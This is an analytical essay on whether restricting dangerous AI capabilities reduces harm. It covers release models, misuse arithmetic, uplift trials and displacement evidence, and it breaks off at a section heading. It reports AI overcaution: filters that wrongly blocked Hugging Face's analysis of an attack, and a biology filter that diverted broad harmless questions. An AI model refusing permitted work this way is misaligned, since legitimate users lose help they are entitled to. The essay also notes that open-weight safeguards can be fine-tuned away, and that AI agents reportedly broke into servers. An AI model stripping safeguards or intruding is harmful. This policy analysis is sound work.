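# Does restricting a dangerous AI capability reduce harm? Substitution, diffusion and indirect effects

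## The argument that one more source of a dangerous capability makes no difference

A dangerous AI capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause serious harm, such as finding ways to break into computers, advising on how to make a pathogen, or producing sexual images of real people. Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they also have legitimate uses. A developer whose model has one must decide who may use it and on what terms, and governments must decide how far to leave that choice to developers. People who favour release often make the "no-difference argument" that one more source of the capability matters little because few users would do harm with it and those few could get it elsewhere.

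Suppose a company has trained a model that reads a program's code and finds vulnerabilities, the mistakes that can let an intruder in. A programmer who learns of a vulnerability can write a patch to repair it, but a criminal can write an exploit, a working attack. Should the company release its model if another company already has one that is about as good?

Something close to this happened in August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on another test, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai planned to let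 anyone download the model about two weeks later. In the notes that accompany *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability had grown faster than it expected as it scaled up the later stages of training.

### Ways to release a model

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their data and code. Three options matter most for the flaw-finding model: hosted access with safeguards, access for selected users, and open weights.

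With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a chat application or a programming interface. The developer can screen both the requests and the answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer can watch for unusual activity, limit how much each account can do, cut accounts off, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Anthropic lets the public use Claude Fable 5 this way but blocks cyber work that could serve attack as well as defence. Bengio and colleagues found that people who try to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate, but a host that discovers abuse can stop it. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*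 reports that Anthropic banned accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

Developers can screen users before giving them access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos to nearly 50 partners through Project Glasswing, and it later invited about 150 more organisations. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. If the selected users reach the model through a hosted interface, the developer can update or withdraw every instance at once, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites as an advantage of starting small. Giving selected users a copy of the weights is much less secure, since any of them can pass the files on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)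 rates this kind of restriction as unreliable, though still a barrier. A developer can also share a model's results without giving access to the model itself. Since August 2026 Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot use the scan to ask the model for an exploit.

When a model's weights are open, anyone can download it, and the developer loses all these controls over the downloaded copies. Z.ai acknowledged this about GLM-5.3, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A user can run the model unobserved on private hardware and can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Most users don't need to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI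 Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for everyone else. Websites that host models can take such copies down, which deters casual users, but a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out, so some developers release models in stages. Z.ai, whose staff co-wrote the framework with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

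### What a release changes, and for whom

Availability is how easily a given person can obtain and use a capability, taking into account money, skill, effort, awareness and legal risk. It varies from person to person. Mythos 5 is available to a water company that has joined Project Glasswing but not to a thief. Downloading a large open-weight model may cost nothing, but Tse and colleagues point out that running and adapting the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. An organised gang would therefore find it much easier than a teenager with a laptop.

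The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into forty companies in a year, but would have broken into thirty with other tools. The release has a counterfactual impact of ten break-ins, even though the model was used in forty. The figure can be negative if defenders use the model to fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited.

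Break-ins and repairs are both first-order effects, meaning harms or benefits from a particular use of the released capability. For example, a thief might use it to find a flaw in a hospital's records system and steal the records, or a volunteer might use it to find a flaw in a popular program and fix it before anyone attacks. In each case, an investigator could in principle identify the user, the use and the result.

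A second-order effect is a change that results from how others respond to the model's release or use. For example, a competitor that is losing customers might publish its own model months earlier than planned. Other hospitals might read about the theft and move money from wards to computer security. Neither the competitor nor the hospitals need to have used the model themselves.

Systemic effects are changes in a shared institution or network that nobody could find by adding up separate incidents. For example, much software depends on free programs that small groups of volunteers maintain. If thousands of people use the model to look for flaws in those programs and report whatever it finds, the volunteers may fall behind, and reports of serious flaws may wait for weeks among trivial ones. Everyone who relies on the programs is then less safe, including people no one has attacked. This can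 happen even if every report is accurate and well meant, and a list of break-ins would not reveal it.

An effect can be both second-order, which describes how it comes about, and systemic, which describes where it takes hold. If companies react to a run of attacks by refusing automatic updates, the effect is second-order because they are responding to uses of the model, and systemic because it changes how repairs reach the whole network. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" more loosely, for matters such as AI's effect on jobs, but they too expect some harms to arise as AI systems interact with institutions and with one another, and safeguards on a single model may not prevent these harms.

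### The seven premises

Supporters rarely set the no-difference argument out in full. Written down step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Few users would misuse the capability.
2. Those who would misuse it can get it elsewhere.
3. The capability will soon spread anyway.
4. Defenders need the capability too.
5. So the risk that the release adds to what already exists is small.
6. The harm from the release is the sum of the individual misuses.
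7. A supplier whose restraint changes nothing does no wrong by supplying.

Each of the first three premises lowers the estimate of how much harm the release adds. In an invented example, a hundred of the flaw-finding model's million users would attack somebody. Ninety of them would have used a different model anyway, so the release adds ten attackers. If an equivalent model is free to everyone six months later, the release adds those ten only for six months. Under the premise about defenders, all the flaws that honest users repair then count against whatever harm the ten do in that time, and the remaining harm looks small.

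People who know the field support these points, including some who favour caution. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though they worry about highly motivated attackers. Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on the question, sums up what supporters of open weights think about other sources with the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic has said it expects many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

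The fifth premise is a conclusion about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a framework for judging open models around this concept. Developers also reason this way. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers compared them with open-weight models that people could already download, and in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) they judged the marginal risk of release to be small. Tse and colleagues accept the general principle that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

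The argument needs its last two premises, though they often go unstated. The first is that the extra harm consists only of the extra misuses. Without it, we can't conclude from a short list of extra misuses that the extra harm is small, because the list leaves out second-order and systemic effects. The second is a moral principle about what a supplier owes to people who would probably have suffered anyway, which is needed to conclude that the developer may go ahead because the extra harm is small.

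### The case for release at its strongest

Supporters of release can accept that a capability is dangerous. In July 2026, amid reports that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies and organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It first appeared with 25 names, and CBS News later counted more than 70 companies behind it. The signatories granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer cannot control them after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks, and a ban would deprive defenders of those models.

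Harm to legitimate users is a large part of this case. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) favour some restrictions, but in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* they describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction can easily reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into its servers. CBS News reported that when the company's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that Z.ai announced in August.

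One drawback of selected access is that somebody has to choose who gets it. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. Restricting open weights also has drawbacks unrelated to security. Open weights let a clinic process patients' records without sending them to another company, let researchers examine a model's inner workings, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model that its maker would never have adapted for them. The Cato Institute argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

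This argument is serious. Withholding the flaw-finding model will certainly disadvantage honest users to some extent, but it helps only if some attackers would have used this model, cannot find another, and will still lack one next year. Withholding it might even do harm if users move to a less careful supplier. In this form, the argument covers only models that roughly match what people can already get. It does not settle what the first developer to reach a new capability should do.

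Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter within days and agreed with much of this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He disagreed with the signatories about defence. A model that finds flaws in software may help the people who repair them, but Amodei fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence against it took years. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

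His example shows how the premise about defenders could hold for one capability and fail for another, and the other premises also vary by case. The first six are mainly empirical. An intelligence service can probably find software flaws without the new model, but a student perhaps cannot, so the claim about other sources may be true only for the intelligence service. How soon a capability spreads depends on how hard it is to copy. The seventh premise is moral, and people's willingness to accept it also depends on the case. Many would accept it from a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives, but few would accept it from a chemist who sells the ingredients of a nerve agent to a customer who could have bought them elsewhere.

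## Why a small share of harmful users can be enough

Few people want to hurt strangers, so the first premise of the no-difference argument is probably true of most capabilities. Even in the invented case of the flaw-finding model, the hundred attackers were only one in ten thousand users. But a developer can't estimate harm from the share of harmful users alone, because it also depends on how many people have access and how often attempts to cause harm succeed.

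### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Let N be the number of people with access to a model, p the share of them who try to use it for a particular kind of attack, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is then

N × p × s.

If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − ps)^N.

The chance that a randomly chosen user attempts an attack and succeeds is ps. The chance that this user does not carry out a successful attack is therefore 1 − ps, and the chance that none of the N users succeeds is (1 − ps)^N.

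Suppose that 10 million people can use the model, one in a million of them tries to use it for an attack, and 1% of attempts succeed. Ten people try, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, even though all the other users are harmless.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows. Its second row uses Bengio and colleagues' figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems.

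| Case | People with access | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Wider access | 700 million | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 7 | 99.9% |
| Fewer people try | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Attempts succeed more often | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1 | 63% |
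| Selected access | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Success nearly impossible | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

In the last two cases the risk is negligible. Even if a developer were wrong by a factor of ten about any one input, the chance of an attack would still be no more than one in a thousand. The last row might describe a model that explains a weapon whose main ingredient almost nobody can obtain. The risk can also be negligible because the harm is mild. The formula counts successes without measuring how much harm each one does, and a one-in-ten chance of an extra prank call doesn't justify withholding a capability.

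Independence is a strong assumption. All ten attackers might rely on the same answer from a model. If that answer has a 1% chance of being right, and everyone who follows a right answer succeeds, the expected number of successes is still 0.1, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of ten. Imitation would also break the assumption, because one successful attack may prompt other people to try.

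Some of these attacks would have happened without the release. The release adds N × (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀) expected successes, where p₀ and s₀ are the values of p and s without the model, and p₁ and s₁ are the values with it. In the starting case, if the same ten people would have tried anyway with a 0.8% chance of success each, the model adds 0.02 expected successes instead of 0.1. The release adds little for attackers who can easily switch to another source, because their s₀ is already high.

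### The people whose behaviour a release changes

Most users would not attack anyone, however easy it became. A trained virologist with a grudge might succeed without help, and someone who has never studied science might fail even with excellent instructions. Releasing the model matters for people who have a motive but are held back by a lack of skill, money or patience that the model could help them overcome. Some are opportunistic users, who would misuse a capability if it were easy but would not work hard to get it. Others are determined actors, who have the motive and resources to look for another source when one closes but still lack a particular skill.

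A model's effect on the average user is therefore a misleading measure of its risk. Suppose a model leaves 999,999 people as dangerous as before and gives the millionth a 10% chance of causing an epidemic. The average user's chance of causing an epidemic rises by only one in ten million, but at that rate a developer with 100 million users should expect ten epidemics.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning to choose participants for a trial at Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. For biology, they wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but had no degree in the subject. They argued that people with no training could not act on a model's guidance and that experts could plan an attack without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review,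 also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Experts are outside the group only if they could already make the weapon in question. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who seek known chemical or biological weapons, so its assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed them up.

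Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the company gave twenty people without scientific training five hours to plan, on paper, how to make a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model from China. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help, which is a fair description of the typical participant. But if a model really can help one novice in ten get that much further, the typical participant's result matters little. The trial can't show whether Kimi helped the high scorer, because no group worked without AI and that person might have done well anyway.

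### How rare such people are

Nobody has measured p directly. The closest evidence is the record of known plots, which Gupta and colleagues took from a database of incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons outside state programmes. It contains 89 biological plots in which somebody apparently meant to release an agent. Of these, 23 led to the use of an agent, four caused ten or more casualties, and none caused a hundred or more. Chemical plots were more common and more deadly, with 387 plots leading to 214 uses and 11 attacks with at least a hundred casualties.

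Eighty-nine plots amount to about one for every 90 million people alive today, far fewer than the one in a million in the worked example. This supports the first premise. But even if p were one in 90 million, about eight of 700 million users would try, and if each had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 7.5%. The record is compatible with a success rate of 1% or much lower for mass-casualty attacks.

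The calculation is crude because the plots accumulated over many years, some involved groups, and others surely escaped notice. More importantly, the database omits people who gave up before they had a plan, and those are the people whose behaviour a new capability might change.

Motive and ability may coincide less often than chance would suggest, because scientific training takes years and people who complete it usually have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members, although its attempts at biological weapons failed. If the world has been safe partly because people who want to cause mass death seldom know how, a tool that supplies the knowledge weakens that protection, even if it creates no new motives. The tool would raise s among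 people who already have a motive, and the formula should use their chance of success rather than the average user's.

Experts are more pessimistic than the historical record would suggest. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even with practical safeguards. These estimates are opinions, and they cover attacks by governments as well as by individuals, so they provide little evidence about p.

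### What trials of uplift have found

Researchers can learn more about s from trials that measure uplift, which is how much the AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Most of the recent trials concern biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time without their safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76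 without it (6.6%).

This null result is weak because almost everybody failed. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models, but a modest effect or no effect remains possible.

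The results look quite different when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study has weaknesses, including that only ten people did the written tests, taking turns with and without AI, and that a few participants found some of the questions online.

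A large gain in planning can leave the overall chance of success low. Suppose an attack needs a sound plan and then successful laboratory work. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 10% to 90% while the chance of success in the laboratory stays at 1%, the overall chance rises ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, but more than 99% of attempts still fail. Real attackers also need a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied in their study. Practical technique was another obstacle, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

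Some of these obstacles are shrinking. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill only partly explains the failures. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what a novice could do with a current model.

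Developers have mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and they no longer did after Amazon added safeguards. Biological plans gave the least cause for concern. But the researchers compared whole groups, so they could have missed a large gain by a few people.

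Anthropic's trials are smaller. In 2025 it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the weaker Sonnet 4. In 2026 Anthropic ran a virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary of the results, *Section 2*, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second, catastrophic-scenario trial, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

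None of these trials is large enough to detect rare successes. If one motivated novice in a thousand could succeed with AI, a group of 77 would probably contain no such person, but among hundreds of millions of users there might be someone who could succeed and would try. This is one reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

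### Why a refusal works as a policy

The same reasoning applies to a single request. A model may receive the same request from a nurse, a novelist and a poisoner. It usually can't check which of them is writing, so if it answers one, it in effect answers all of them.

Anthropic applies this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" and asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. In one example, users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Claude should probably answer, because most of them would be curious or asking for safety reasons, the information is easy to find, and it would help the few malicious users very little. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant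 to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

The constitution says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It also says Claude may help with other tasks even if most people asking mean ill, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. "Could" seems to mean people who would do harm, rather than everyone able to, since the surrounding text discusses users' intentions.

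A simple model shows when such a low threshold makes sense. Let q be the share of people sending a message who intend harm, h the expected harm that an answer adds for each of them, and b the benefit of an answer to each honest sender. Refusing does more good than harm when

q × h > (1 − q) × b.

Suppose an answer is worth £5 to an honest user. If one in a million people who ask is malicious, refusing everyone is justified only when answering that person adds more than about £5 million of expected harm. A serious chance of an epidemic far exceeds that threshold, but help with a petty fraud does not. Publishing open weights is an extreme form of answering everyone, because the developer gives everyone the same capability and cannot withdraw it later.

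### The cost to honest users

A one-in-a-million rule would make a model useless if it were applied to mild harms, since almost any practical knowledge could help somebody do something wrong. If a malicious user could do only £500 of extra damage, then on the same figures the model should refuse only when at least about one sender in a hundred is malicious. Anthropic's constitution says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and it lists refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms as a failure. Whether a small chance of misuse justifies refusing depends on how severe the harm would be, which a model has to estimate from a few lines of text.

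Developers often misjudge which requests to block. After the release of Claude Fable 5, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that its filter diverted a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the filter and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, while still diverting requests it considered dual-use. A cut that large suggests that the original filter had caught many questions that Anthropic itself did not think worth blocking.

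Better training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. One stage of its safety training made it better at handling harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, and a later stage did the reverse. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests but handled single harmful ones somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

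When harmful requests are rare, even a modest error rate affects many honest people. If a million people sent Beam requests like those in the tests, and one in a thousand meant harm, the model would refuse 889 of the 1,000 harmful requests and fail to answer about 185,000 harmless ones. Everyday use would produce far fewer mistakes, because the test requests concerned sensitive subjects. On a separate biology test, Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless questions but refused only 64.6% of the dangerous ones.

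A developer can ease this conflict by finding out more about who is asking. Anthropic runs a programme that gives vetted life scientists fuller access. If the vetting works, a much smaller share of them will be malicious than of the public, so an answer too risky to give the public may be reasonable to give them. But the developer will still refuse an honest student who can't qualify.

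## Do blocked users switch to another source?

A developer that turns away a would-be attacker prevents harm only if that person doesn't get similar help elsewhere. The second premise of the no-difference argument is that they will, which requires both that another source exists and that people switch to it. It is often easy to check whether another source exists, but harder to know whether people will switch. Most of the good evidence on switching comes from research outside AI, on suicide, crime prevention, illegal drugs and cyberattacks for hire.

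### The displacement rate

Substitution is a user's switch to another source or method when one closes. The displacement rate, d, is the share of blocked harmful activity that reappears through substitution. If a restriction blocks activity that would have done harm H, and each substitute does as much harm as the act it replaces, then

harm prevented = H × (1 − d).

Substitutes are often less effective, and sometimes more dangerous. Let r be the harm from a typical displaced act divided by the harm from the act it replaces. Then

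harm prevented = H × (1 − d × r).

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model keeps it private, which blocks 100 break-ins, but criminals carry out 60 of them anyway with other tools. The displacement rate, r, is 60%, and the restriction has prevented 40 break-ins. If the other tools are less effective and each displaced break-in does half the damage, the restriction has prevented the equivalent of 70. But if the criminals move to a model that nobody monitors and each displaced break-in does twice the damage before anyone notices, the restriction has added the equivalent of 20. A restriction backfires whenever r is greater than 1/d, where d is the damage done by a displaced break-in divided by the damage the blocked one would have done.

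The displacement rate should measure the share of harm that continues, rather than the share of people who switch. For example, a restriction might block 90 opportunistic users, who would each do one unit of harm, and ten determined actors, who would each do ten. If 10% of the opportunistic users and 90% of the determined actors switch to another source, only 18 of the 100 people continue, but they do 99 of the original 190 units of harm. The displacement rate is therefore 52%. A developer that counted blocked accounts would greatly overestimate how effective its restriction was.

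### When switching would be complete

The no-difference argument is exactly right only if d × r equals 1. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered what this would take. They were examining safety policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They argue that, even if the two models are equally capable, the total risk of misuse stays the same only under three conditions:

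- Bad actors know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little friction.
- Using both models together is no more useful to them than using one.

Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. Someone planning an attack may not know which model would help most, because developers don't always publish what their models can do, and may use a famous model instead of a more capable one. If the famous model's developer then relaxes its safeguards, this person gets help they would not have found otherwise. Williams and colleagues think switching probably takes little effort in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can require computing power and technical work. They consider the last condition the least likely to hold, because people can misuse several models together, using each for the parts of a task that suit it.

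These are judgements rather than measurements, and a condition can fail without mattering much in practice. For example, if 95% of would-be attackers know about an equally good model and can switch to it in a minute, the no-difference argument is nearly right about them.

### Switching in a market

Economists can estimate displacement for ordinary goods from how buyers and sellers respond to prices. When one supplier withdraws a unit from a competitive market, the price rises slightly, so other suppliers produce more and some buyers buy less. The elasticity of supply, Es, is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise. Ed is normally negative, so the calculation uses its absolute value, |Ed|.

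Let Q be the total quantity sold and x the proportional rise in price. Other suppliers add Es × Q × x units, and buyers cut their purchases by |Ed| × Q × x units. Together these responses must make up for the missing unit:

(Es × Q × x) + (|Ed| × Q × x) = 1.

Therefore Q × x = 1 / (Es + |Ed|), and total use falls by

|Ed| / (Es + |Ed|).

The remainder, Es / (Es + |Ed|), is the displacement rate. If |Ed| is 0.5 and Es is 1.5, use falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of supply removed, and displacement is 75%. Displacement is complete only if buyers ignore the price or other suppliers can expand without raising it.

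Software comes close to that second exception. Once a model's weights are public, another million people can download them at almost no cost to anyone. Es is then practically infinite, and the formula predicts that the withdrawal of one copy will not reduce use at all. (Hosted services are less extreme, because the host pays for the computing power behind each answer.)

The main barriers to using a dangerous capability are effort, skill and legal risk rather than money. When a source closes, the next easiest one may present similar barriers or much higher ones. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a tool that takes a minute to learn, 300 of them would spend an afternoon setting up an alternative, and 20 would spend a month. If the tool closes, 30% would switch if the next easiest alternative takes an afternoon to set up, but only 2% would if it takes a month.

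If there are two well-known one-minute tools, closing just one would stop almost none of the 1,000 people, while closing both would stop 700. Each supplier can therefore truthfully say that withdrawing its tool alone would make almost no difference.

### Impulsive acts

The best-known evidence against complete displacement concerns suicide in Britain. In the early 1960s many homes burned coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide, and domestic gas accounted for about two-fifths of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade or so the gas industry switched to less toxic gas. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced such a change.

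Figures that a minister gave the UK Parliament allow a rough estimate of displacement. Among men in England and Wales, gas suicides fell from 1,189 in 1964 to 100 in 1973, a drop of 1,089. Suicides by all other methods rose from 1,941 to 2,150, an increase of 209. If switching explained the whole increase, it offset about 19% of the drop (209/1,089). The table shows the same calculation with rates from a systematic review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*.

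| Population | Period | Change in gas suicides | Change in all suicides | Implied displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, England and Wales | 1964 to 1973 | −1,089 deaths | −880 deaths | 19% |
| England and Wales | 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.65 per 100,000 | −8.00 per 100,000 | 8% |
| Scotland | 1962 to 1975 | −4.00 per 100,000 | −0.94 per 100,000 | 77% |
| Northern Ireland | 1964 to 1988 | −2.06 per 100,000 | +4.27 per 100,000 | 307% |

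The figure for Northern Ireland can't be a real displacement rate, because suicide there rose for other reasons over a period that included years of civil conflict. Scotland is harder to interpret. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a follow-up to *The British gas suicide story and its criminological implications* (1988), Clarke and Mayhew examined why the change of gas seemed to achieve less in Scotland and the Netherlands. They concluded that suicides by other methods had happened to rise at the same time, which hid the benefit. This is plausible, but the same uncertainty affects the English figures. If other methods would have become less common without the change of gas, then 19% is too low.

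Some people probably switched to another suicide method. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel's *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* found that increases in another method partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, found that gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable data, while suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three.

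*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* offers two reasons why more people didn't switch: suicidal crises are usually short, and people often prefer one method. An obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. People who do switch may also be more likely to survive if the other method is less lethal. The percentages in the table are based on deaths, so they already combine d and r.

Researchers can sometimes distinguish switching from coincidence by checking whether the same kinds of people are involved. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* examines a ban in South Korea, after which pesticides' share of suicides fell from 21.8% to 7.2% and another method's share rose from 3.1% to 14.5%. Most of that increase probably came from different people, since 55% of those who died by pesticide were 65 or older, compared with 7% of those who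 died by the other method. The other method's share had also begun to rise in 2008, several years before the ban. The same check would be useful when misuse of one AI tool rises after another closes.

Studies of ordinary crime also suggest that displacement is not automatic. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27%. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) similarly concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" when police concentrated on particular places.

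The 26% counts any sign of displacement, however small, so it is not a displacement rate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Evaluators who watch only the neighbouring streets can also miss displacement, such as a burglar moving to another city or taking up fraud.

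A burglar who changes districts has to travel and learn the new area, but someone refused by one chatbot can open another in a few seconds. The crime studies are therefore weak evidence about AI. The gas case is more relevant to impulsive AI misuse, such as making a sexual image of an acquaintance, which Grok and the now-closed site MrDeepfakes made easier. It has little bearing on someone planning a biological attack, who can spend months looking for another model. Britain also changed the gas in almost every home, whereas a developer acting alone can restrict only its own model.

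### Suppliers who rebuild

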